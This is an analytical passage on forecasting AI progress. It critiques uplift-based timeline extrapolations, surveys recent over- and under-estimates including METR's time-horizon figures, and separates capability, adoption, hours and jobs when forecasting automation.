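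Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a method they prefer, which uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double and extrapolate to the level they expect from an Automated Coder. This is an improvement because uplift is closer to what people get done at work, but the method depends heavily on the kind of number that is hardest to measure in field studies.

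METR's survey of technical workers illustrates how sensitive the method could be. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. This is only an illustration, because value isn't the same as speed and most respondents don't work at leading AI companies. From 2025 to 2026, (uplift − 1) rose from 0.3 to 1.0, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, uplift would reach ten, an arbitrary target, in early 2028. At the pace respondents forecast for the following year, (uplift − 1) would double about every 20 months, and uplift would reach ten in 2031.

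The starting point is just as uncertain. Developers in METR's 2025 trial took 19% longer with AI, which is an uplift of 0.84. That makes (uplift − 1) negative, so it has no doubling time. Those developers weren't typical, and AI companies' engineers may well have gained at the time. But a forecaster who prefers the trial to people's memories needs some other estimate for that year to use the method.

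Forecasters have recently both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario their group had published in April 2025. They later revised the figure to about 75%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (with an interval from 5.3 to 66), and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

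After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues calculated that acceleration from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. That's a big change to base on one assessment whose main evidence is secret, and they published it quickly, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors. But it isn't unreasonable, because if METR is roughly right, the measured speedup at the company that matters most is well above what careful forecasters had expected.

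Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and says that a naive extrapolation, in which each acceleration feeds the next, reaches superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that no part of the research becomes the new bottleneck, but a new bottleneck appeared in every workflow studied outside AI companies.

### Which question is the forecast about?

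"When will AI automate customer support?" can be a question about capability, adoption, hours worked or jobs, which change at different speeds. Capability can change in weeks, as it did when the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 21% to 41.3%. In Denmark, adoption took a couple of years to reach half of the workforce, and most of that use was light. Hours worked depend on how much checking the AI's output needs, how much new demand appears, and what managers do with the time saved. The number of jobs also depends on staff turnover, so a call centre where people leave often can shrink much faster than a government department where people stay for decades, even if AI saves both the same number of hours.

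Forecasters should also give a date for what they measure and specify who will do the remaining work. The forecast "Agents will complete 80% of eight-hour tasks by the end of 2027" could come true while staff hours stay flat, if people use the agents to attempt five times as many tasks. To forecast hours, forecasters would have to estimate how much more the organisation will attempt and how long people will spend on the 20% of tasks that agents fail.

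Forecasts for AI research and for the wider economy need separate evidence. We can't use the Danish records to predict how fast Anthropic will improve its models, since most of the workers in them were using early chatbots in offices that had changed very little. A doubling at Anthropic is equally poor evidence about accounting payrolls next year. The two are connected, because faster research produces better models, which raise the share of work that people can delegate without checking. But an accounting firm would still have to decide to delegate the work, and its clients and regulators would have to accept accounts that no person had checked.
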